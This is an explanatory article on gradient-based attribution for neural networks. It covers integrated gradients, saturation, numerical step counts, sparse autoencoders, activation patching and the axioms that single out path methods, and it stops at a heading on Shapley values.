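# Integrated gradients and gradient-based attribution, from inputs to internal features

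## Background: gradients, attribution and the parts of a network

Gradient-based attribution techniques explain a single output of a neural network. They use derivatives to estimate how much each part of the input, or each unit inside the network, contributed to that output. The best-known technique, integrated gradients, averages derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and applied it to images, text and molecules. Researchers now also use it on the internal parts of language models.

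### The attribution problem

Let F be a function that represents the network, taking n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returning one number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a second input x′ called the baseline. They argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. The baseline represents the absence of that cause, and for object recognition they suggest a black image.

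Attribution is easy for a linear model, but even there an input's importance can mean either its slope or its contribution to the output. This ambiguity recurs throughout the subject. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. An extra euro adds 1.05 euros to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and 10 euros if it goes into the second. But if the investor puts 50,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 52,500 euros of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Ranking the investments by slope and by contribution therefore gives opposite orders, and both are correct.

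For a linear model with a baseline of zero, coefficient times value is hard to dispute as a measure of contribution, and the contributions add up to the output (apart from any constant term). Neural networks are not linear, so generalising this rule to them requires choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method makes at least one such choice, explicitly or implicitly, about what absence means, which path to follow, which perturbations count as nearby, or what quantity to conserve.

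### Gradients and saturation

The gradient of F at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each entry is a local slope, the change in output per unit of change in xᵢ when xᵢ changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes all n slopes in a single backward pass, however large n is. Gradient methods are attractive mainly because they need so little computation.

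The trouble comes from the nonlinear functions between layers. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). Its slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU to show what can go wrong:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 produced all of the output. This is called saturation, which means that the variable has already had its effect and the function is flat around the input.

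Saturation can make an input that matters appear to have no effect, whether we measure its gradient or remove it alone. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small two-input network that amounts to y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), evaluated where both inputs equal 1. Both slopes are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. The output drops only when both are set to 0.

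Abrupt changes in slope cause a different fault, a jump in the attribution scores. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs zero until x exceeds 10. Just above 10, the output is tiny, but input times gradient assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the bias. Just below 10, it assigns zero to both.

### Attribution methods before integrated gradients

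Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of a classifier's predicted probability to explain a single prediction. They tried it on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, and the gradients matched some established chemistry, including the fact that steroids are immune to one normally toxic chemical group. The gradient can vanish at the centre of a cluster of data points, so there they turned to second derivatives, which identify the relevant direction but not its sign. Where the predicted probability is flat throughout a region, they had no exact remedy, only a smoother approximation of the classifier.

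*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to large image networks. Its saliency map gives each pixel the absolute value of the class score's derivative with respect to that pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. The paper justifies this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the network near the image as a linear model whose weights are the gradient. Using these maps to locate objects, the researchers reached 46.4% error in a 2013 competition without training on object positions, while the winner, which was trained on them, reached 29.9%. The maps therefore contained information about where objects were. However, taking the absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

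*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the backward pass handles ReLUs. Like ordinary backpropagation, it sets the signal to zero at each ReLU whose input was negative, but it also does so wherever the incoming backward signal is negative. The resulting pictures are sharper but no longer show a true gradient, and Shrikumar and colleagues note that they can omit inputs that count against the output.

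Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the input's value, or by its difference from a baseline, so the result takes the input's sign and size into account. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product with a zero baseline as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if that input went to zero. The estimate is still zero in a saturated region, because the gradient there is zero.

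Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays constant. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a neuron k with relevance Rₖ passes to each of its inputs i the amount

Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ

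where aᵢ is the input neuron's activation and wᵢₖ the weight between them. An input that supplied half of the weighted sum gets half of the relevance. This looks quite unlike a derivative, but Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP, with a small constant in the denominator for numerical stability, coincides with input times gradient when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. On such networks it therefore has the same problem with saturation.

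DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, uses finite differences instead of slopes. The user picks a reference input and runs the network on it to get a reference activation for every neuron. Under the Rescale rule, the method replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity with Δy/Δx, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. It multiplies these ratios through the layers as the chain rule does with derivatives. For the two-input network above, with a reference of (0, 0), each input receives ½ and the total is 1, the actual change in output.

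Ancona and colleagues interpret DeepLIFT as a fast, one-step approximation to integrated gradients. They found that the two methods gave similar results on simple models, but that DeepLIFT did poorly on recurrent networks whose gates multiply activations together. In those networks, its contributions need not sum to the change in output. Attention in transformers also multiplies activations, which is a reason for caution in applying unmodified DeepLIFT to them.

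### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replace each token with its embedding, a vector from a learned table. Tokens are discrete, so the model's output has no derivative with respect to them. Gradient methods for text use derivatives with respect to the coordinates of the embeddings instead.

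From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, and this running vector is the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to the stream rather than replacing what was there. The vector at the end is therefore the sum of the embedding and every update along the way. (A normalisation step rescales the stream before each layer takes its input, so the layers themselves still respond nonlinearly.)

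A layer has two kinds of component:

- An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, then adds to the stream a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens.
- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, applies a nonlinear function, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector that goes back into the stream.

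After the last layer, the model produces a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

An attribution explains a single number, and for language models researchers often choose a logit difference. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", this could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The difference equals the log of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so it measures how strongly the model favours the plural verb. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Probabilities are less convenient because they flatten near 0 and 1, adding another source of saturation. They also depend on the scores of all competing answers. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw class scores for visualising classes because a class's probability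 can rise merely when the other scores fall.

### Sparse autoencoders

An attribution to an MLP neuron is less informative when the neuron responds to several unrelated things, as many do. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but only a few of them are relevant to any one token. A high-dimensional space can contain a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. If the model assigns each concept its own direction, it can fit many more concepts than dimensions with a little interference, and any one neuron will overlap with many of the directions.

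A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a pair of maps, trained separately from the model, that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

z = σ(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder, with weight matrix E and bias b, turns h into a long list of numbers z. The decoder, with matrix D and bias c, turns z into ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column dᵢ of D is an SAE feature, and the number zᵢ is its feature activation on that token. The dictionary normally has many more features than h has entries. For example, an activation of 768 numbers might get 24,576 SAE features, of which a few dozen are active at once. "Feature" also commonly means a part of the input, such as a pixel.

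Variants of the SAE differ mostly in the function σ and in how training keeps z sparse. The original version uses a ReLU and is trained to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. That penalty pushes down all the activations, including those of features that should be strongly active. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its training loss penalizes the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

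Reconstruction is never perfect. Writing e for what the SAE misses, the full decomposition is

h = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e

The difference e = h − ĥ is the error term. Replacing h with ĥ changes the model's later computation, but adding e back restores it exactly. Attribution methods can therefore treat e as one more unit with its own contribution. A large contribution from e means that the dictionary does not capture something important to the output.

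### Ablation and activation patching

The direct way to find out what a unit does is to interfere with it. In ablation, the experimenter sets the unit's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the network, and records the change in output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used ablation to measure how much different layers of an image network contributed to its performance.

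Activation patching is the more general procedure, and it often takes the replacement value from another prompt. In the example above, the experimenter could:

1. run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and record the logit difference between "are" and "is";
2. run it on "The key to the cabinet" and store the activations;
3. run the first prompt again with one unit's activation replaced by its stored value from the second, and record the new logit difference.

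If the preference for "are" shrinks, that unit carried some of the information about number. The second prompt is the baseline, a counterfactual in which only the noun's number differs. Replacing the unit's value with its value on that prompt is usually less disruptive than setting it to zero, which may be a value the unit rarely takes. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about altering pixels, where the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on.

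Patching measures an effect exactly, but each measurement covers only one unit, one replacement value and one prompt, and requires a forward pass. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. Patching all 144 heads is easy, but patching all 36,864 neurons separately at each position of a ten-token prompt takes 368,640 passes, and a study would normally use hundreds of prompts. SAEs multiply the number of units further, although the experimenter can skip features that are inactive in both runs. Researchers are therefore interested in attribution patching, which estimates all of these effects from one gradient. Even a complete set of single patches can miss how units work together, because one unit can compensate for another, as the two-input network shows, and the number of possible combinations doubles with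 every unit added.

### Sensitivity, removal and division

People use attribution scores to answer at least three different questions. The first is how the output responds to a small change in a unit (sensitivity). The gradient measures this by definition. The second is what happens if the unit is set to its baseline value while everything else starts as it was (removal). Ablation and patching test this. The third is how to split the total change in the output from the baseline among all the units so that the shares add up (division). LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all aim to divide the output.

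The small functions from earlier and min(x₁, x₂), which Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, show how much the answers can differ. The baseline is zero throughout.

| Function and input | Sensitivity | Removal | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0, or ½ and ½ |

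In the second row the removal effects sum to 0 and in the third they sum to 2, although the output changed by 1 in both cases. Removal effects are valid measurements, but they are not shares of the output change. Methods that do divide the change among the inputs have a different weakness, which is that they can disagree. In the last cell, integrated gradients gives all the credit for the minimum to x₁, the smaller input, while another rule, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch on, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective". No experiment on the function can decide between them, because both account for the same total.

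This probably explains some of the disagreement between methods in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the outside world. For example, a credit model's attribution to income does not show what a pay rise would do to the applicant. Causal effects are easier to test inside the network, where an experimenter can set any activation, observe the result, and so check gradient estimates of removal effects against the actual effects.

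The questions share some mathematics. Ancona and colleagues point out that the effect of removing xᵢ equals xᵢ multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to xᵢ as xᵢ moves from zero to its actual value and the other inputs stay fixed. Integrated gradients also averages slopes, but it moves all the inputs from the baseline together, so its contributions add up to the change in the output.

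## How integrated gradients is defined and computed

The path that integrated gradients follows is a straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution to input i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The number α measures progress along the line from the baseline x′ (α = 0) to the actual input x (α = 1). With a photograph and a black baseline, α = ½ gives the same photograph at half brightness. Because α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope of F with respect to xᵢ along the line. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the input's change from its baseline value. An attribution is therefore this change times the average slope. It has the same units as the output and can be negative. An input that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero.

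### Completeness

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input. This is the completeness axiom, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let g(α) be the network's output at the point α along the line:

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of each input's slope multiplied by the speed at which that input moves:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

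Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). A ReLU has no derivative where its input is zero, but isolated points do not affect an integral, so the result holds for ordinary networks.

Completeness rules out the failure that saturation causes for plain gradients. If only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input must receive the whole change. Completeness also makes the attributions easier to interpret when the baseline output is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues found for black images, because they then add up to roughly the output itself. They think this matters most when people use the score as a quantity, for example in a model that estimates insurance premiums. But completeness fixes only the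 total, and any other smooth path from x′ to x gives the same total divided differently among the inputs, so the choice of a straight line needs a separate justification.

### Two worked examples

The saturated function from the background section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a gradient of 0 at an input of 2. With a baseline of 0, the path is x = 2α, so the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full change in the output.

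The product F = x₁·x₂ shows a different problem with using a single gradient. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (2, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 6. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α at the point α.

- For x₁, the average slope is 3/2 and the distance is 2, which gives 3.
- For x₂, the slope is 2α, the average slope is 1 and the distance is 3, which also gives 3.

The two attributions sum to 6, as they should. Input times gradient uses the slopes at the end of the path, where both inputs are at their full values. It gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. Each 6 is the effect of removing that input, so treating both as shares of the output counts it twice.

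This double counting can affect current language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying all the inputs by any positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ, then the input-times-gradient scores sum to k times the output. Most modern transformers have gated MLPs, which multiply together two weighted sums of the same vector. The researchers hold the MLP's other nonlinearity fixed, which gives k = 2, so every gated MLP on a path would double the score. They correct for this by halving the gradient at each multiplication. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline makes the correction automatically, because the slopes of such a function are proportional to αᵏ⁻¹, whose average between α = 0 and α = 1 is 1/k.

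### Computing the integral

For a real network nobody can usually write the integral down in closed form. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a Riemann sum, which averages the gradients at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

In practice, the procedure is:

1. Choose the output to explain and a baseline, and compute F(x) and F(x′).
2. Choose a number of steps m and construct the m interpolated inputs.
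3. Run the network forwards and backwards on each one to get its gradient. A computer can process many of them as a batch.
4. Average the gradients, coordinate by coordinate, and multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and start again from step 2.

The user can then sum the attributions over each pixel's colour channels for images, or over each token's embedding coordinates for text. Integrated gradients takes about m times as much compute as a single gradient.

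Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation network because, they said, it was highly nonlinear.

The saturated function shows where the error comes from. With five steps, the sample points are x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, so the estimated attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. For any odd m the estimate is 1 − 1/m, so 25 steps give 0.96 and 101 steps give about 0.99. With an even number of steps, one sample lands exactly on the corner at x = 1. Software normally treats the slope of a ReLU there as zero, so the estimate becomes 1 − 2/m. Ten steps then give 0.8, the same as five steps.

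The result also depends on where the samples are taken. A left sum samples the start of each of the five intervals (0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6) and gives 1.2, which is as far above the true value as the right sum is below it. The trapezoidal rule averages the two sums and gives exactly 1, but requires one extra gradient.

In this example the error is proportional to 1/m, at least for odd m. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which introduces a variant of the method, reports the same rate on synthetic data, where the gap in the sum roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. In real networks, the error often shrinks less regularly.

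### Limits of the sum check

The check in step 5 is cheap, but it tests only the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) gives a short proof that the gap in the sum equals the numerical error in integrating the output's total change. Errors on individual inputs can cancel. For example, take

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1)

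with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2). The output rises from 0 to 2, and each input's true attribution is 1. Five steps of the Riemann sum give 0.8 and 1.2. The total is exactly right, although both attributions are off by 20%.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem is in image classifiers. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the line from the baseline to the image divides into segments, each with a constant gradient. Their algorithm finds every boundary between segments, so they can compute the exact integral from one gradient per segment. They compared this integral with the usual estimate on three networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

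| Network | Segments on the line (average) | Mean error when the sum looks right | Samples to get within 5%, left sum | Samples to get within 5%, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

So an estimate could pass the recommended check and still be wrong by a quarter or more. The remedy does not require much computation. A few hundred samples were enough on average, even where the line had thousands of segments, though these averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule, although every network had some images on which it did worse than the simpler sums.

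Exact integration requires a piecewise linear network, which transformers are not. A more widely usable test is to increase the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions stop changing. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used this test on AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the attributions at 300 steps as the reference, and chose 128 steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applied a similar test to the contributions of particular paths inside an image classifier. With eight steps, the sum of the contributions was within 1% of the output difference. The researchers still used 64 steps, where the numerical error in a single path's contribution was at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

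Some estimators always pass the sum check. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a language model's output probability among its layers, and credits each step along the path with the change in probability that occurs there. The intermediate values cancel when added, so even a single step gives the right total. This is exact for a layer as a whole. Gradients are needed only to divide the layer's contribution among its coordinates, and a correct total again doesn't guarantee that this division is accurate.

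Optimising the positions of the sample points, instead of spacing them evenly, can also reduce the error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Singhi and Swain, 2024) reports that this cuts computation by up to a factor of four.

### Step counts in language models

Until 2024, researchers applying integrated gradients to text mostly picked one number of steps per model, anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, using two earlier transformer models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify news articles and the sentiment of sentences. For 100 texts from each of three datasets, they recorded the smallest number of steps at which the sum came within 5% of the output difference.

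The number of steps needed varied widely from text to text. With the larger BERT model on one news dataset, about 60 texts needed no more than 100 steps and 98 needed no more than 1,000, but some texts still had errors above 700% at 5,000 steps. More steps could also increase the error. On one text, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870.

Makino and colleagues trace this to the gradient, which is close to zero along most of the path and then changes sharply within a narrow range of α that differs between texts. A grid of samples can miss this spike, or land on it and give it too much weight. They recommend setting the number of steps separately for each text, for example by doubling it until the error stabilizes.

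They stop at the first step count that brings the error within 5%, which may sometimes be luck, since the error goes up and down as the number of steps increases. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw the same fluctuation in image networks, and required the estimate to stay accurate for five further step counts. The error is also a percentage of the output difference, so it can be very large when that difference is small. Neither problem undermines the main finding that a fixed number of steps is unreliable.

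Later work on larger, generative models has mostly used hundreds of steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500. The gap in the sum levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but Qwen converged more slowly and erratically, so the researchers used 1,000 for it. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Using 2,048 points for every baseline would have taken 262,144 evaluations. Nobody ran that larger calculation, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

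Studies of a model's internal parts often use far fewer steps. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used seven steps and repeated its analysis with one to six. Its main result, a difference in how similar two sets of attributions were, rose from 0.06 with one step to 0.31 with four, then fell gradually to 0.26 with seven. A comparison of averages can stabilize in this way before the individual scores do.

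Arora and colleagues, citing Makino and colleagues, also say that integrated gradients is noisy on deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately. The cited evidence comes from interpolating word embeddings at the bottom of the network, but Arora and colleagues interpolated activations inside it, where the path may be smoother or rougher. They used only ten steps, so coarse integration could also explain part of any weakness they found in the method.

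Using more steps brings the estimate closer to the integral but does not correct for a poorly chosen path. For example, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that the unnatural inputs between a zero baseline and real text distort attributions in language models.

### The original applications

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on five networks and did not have to modify any of them. Some of their results are just pictures that look right, but others are discoveries that someone could go on to check, and these are much better evidence.

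For GoogleNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, integrated gradients with a black baseline picked out the distinctive parts of objects more clearly than the gradient multiplied by the image. For a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, the attributions were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edge of the spots and negative in the interior, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundaries of lesions. In a system that translates English into German, the attribution for "und" went mostly to "and", and that for "morgen" mostly to "morning".

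All of this agrees with what a person would expect from the image or sentence, but that doesn't show that it reflects what the network computed. If a retinopathy network relied on an irrelevant mark left by the camera, an accurate attribution would highlight the mark and look wrong to a doctor, while an inaccurate one that highlighted lesions would look right.

The question classifier predicts what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Many of its attributions matched rules that people already used, for example that "how many" signals a number, and "total number" suggested a new rule. But for the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" unexpectedly counted towards the yes/no prediction. A first name should not affect the answer type, so the network had probably picked up an accidental pattern in its training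 data. An experimenter could test this by swapping the name in many questions and checking whether the predictions change. The 2017 paper reports no such test, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

In the chemistry application, the researchers did check what the attributions suggested. They were studying networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target such as an enzyme. For one molecule in one network, completeness let them express contributions as shares of the score. Pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46%, and all other pairs contributed −3%. In another network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms, which a chemist would expect to matter. The researchers then examined the architecture and confirmed the problem without relying on the attributions. The network did not fully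 combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally.

One success like this shows that the method can reveal a real flaw, but not how often it misleads, because nobody knew the true contributions for any of the five networks. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this problem and could not find an experiment that solved it. They considered measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a box hand-drawn around the object, but the surroundings can matter too. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf, which the network may have used. They concluded that no empirical test they could think of would separate the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. They therefore proposed axioms, which are properties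 that any attribution method should have, and asked which methods satisfy them.

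## Proofs that single out integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that earlier attribution methods each break a basic axiom, and that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies all their axioms. Their counterexamples to the earlier methods are sound, but their uniqueness proof had gaps. Other researchers found these gaps in 2021 and 2022 and then closed them by adding axioms, some of which are harder to accept than the original ones.

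### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one variable and give different outputs, that variable gets a non-zero attribution. | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) changes as x goes from 0 to 2, so x must get some credit. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A variable that never affects the output gets zero. | In F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², x₂ gets 0. |
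| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. | x + x and 2x get the same attribution. |
| Linearity | The attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G. | If a system averages two models' scores, its attributions are the average of theirs. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). | If a score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, they add up to 0.8. |
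| Symmetry preservation | Two variables get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. | If x₁ and x₂ both go from 0 to 1, they get equal shares of any function of x₁ + x₂. |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness, as explained earlier. Implementation invariance holds because the method uses only the function's derivatives, which don't depend on how a network computes the function. Linearity and sensitivity (b) follow from the ordinary rules for derivatives.

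### How earlier methods break the axioms

Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a) on the saturated function in the table because the slope at x = 2 is zero. Multiplying the slope by the input still gives zero.

Guided backpropagation breaks it too. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But guided backpropagation gives x₂ zero attribution at every input, because it discards negative signals and the backward signal that reaches the ReLU around x₂ is never positive.

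DeepLIFT and LRP avoid the saturation problem but break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare f with a second network:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts of f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output zero, so f and g are the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1 and the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are:

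| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

DeepLIFT's attributions differ between f and g because of the outer ReLU. In f, the input to that ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. In g, its input goes from 0 to 1 and the ratio is 1. Each pair of attributions adds up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem.

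Sundararajan and colleagues explain this by saying that the chain rule does not hold for discrete differences. With derivatives, multiplying through the intermediate steps gives the same answer however the computation is split up. The formula they give to show that differences lack this property has a single number at each stage, and in that case the ratios cancel and the property holds. For differences, the rule fails only when a node combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU does here.

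This could matter in practice because a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function with different weights. Training might reach different weights from different random starting points, and the explanation would then change even though the model's behaviour had not.

### Path methods and cost sharing

Integrated gradients belongs to a family called path methods. Let γ(t) be any smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The attribution to input i along this path is

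aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t)) / ∂xᵢ] · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which xᵢ is moving. A straight line at constant speed gives integrated gradients.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates how the path affects attributions with F = x₁·x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If we draw the path in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution to x₁ is the area under the path and the attribution to x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives ½ to each. A path that moves x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 1 gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The two attributions always sum to 1, the area of the square.

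Every path method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. To show that no other methods do, Sundararajan and colleagues turned to the economics of cost sharing. Suppose several customers use a shared facility and must divide F(x), the cost of meeting their demands x. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is the same as a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described in 1974, under which each customer pays their demand multiplied by the average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero.

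In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that any cost-sharing rule satisfying completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. The paths in his theorem are monotone, meaning that no coordinate reverses direction. Implementation invariance is automatic in his setting because economists work with the cost function itself. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) cites this theorem as proof that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy the four axioms.

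### The symmetry argument

The remaining step is to choose a path. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that only the straight line preserves symmetry. Their proof, with a corrected test function from Lerma and Lucas, goes roughly as follows.

1. Take a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, and suppose that the path between them is not straight. Then at some point two variables have different values. Say that xᵢ stays ahead of xⱼ while both move from a value a to a value b.
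2. Let c(x) be 0 when x is below a, x − a between a and b, and b − a above b. Define F = c(xᵢ)·c(xⱼ).
3. Swapping xᵢ and xⱼ does not change F, and both variables go from 0 to 1, so a symmetry-preserving method must give them equal attributions.
4. F changes only while the variables are between a and b, where it behaves like the product in the square. Because xᵢ is ahead, the path runs below the diagonal. The area under it is smaller than the area above it, so xᵢ gets less than xⱼ, which breaks the axiom.

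The original proof used a function whose definition contradicts itself when one variable is below a and the other is above b. Lerma and Lucas also tightened the conditions for completeness. The 2017 paper requires a function that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Cantor's staircase meets that condition and rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas instead require a limit on how steep the function can be and a derivative at almost every point of the path.

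Ordinary ReLU networks meet the steepness condition but can fail the other one. For example, the partial derivatives of max(x₁, x₂) do not exist where x₁ = x₂. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of these points, so integrated gradients is undefined along it. Software would still return an answer, because it assigns a slope there by convention.

### Shapley values

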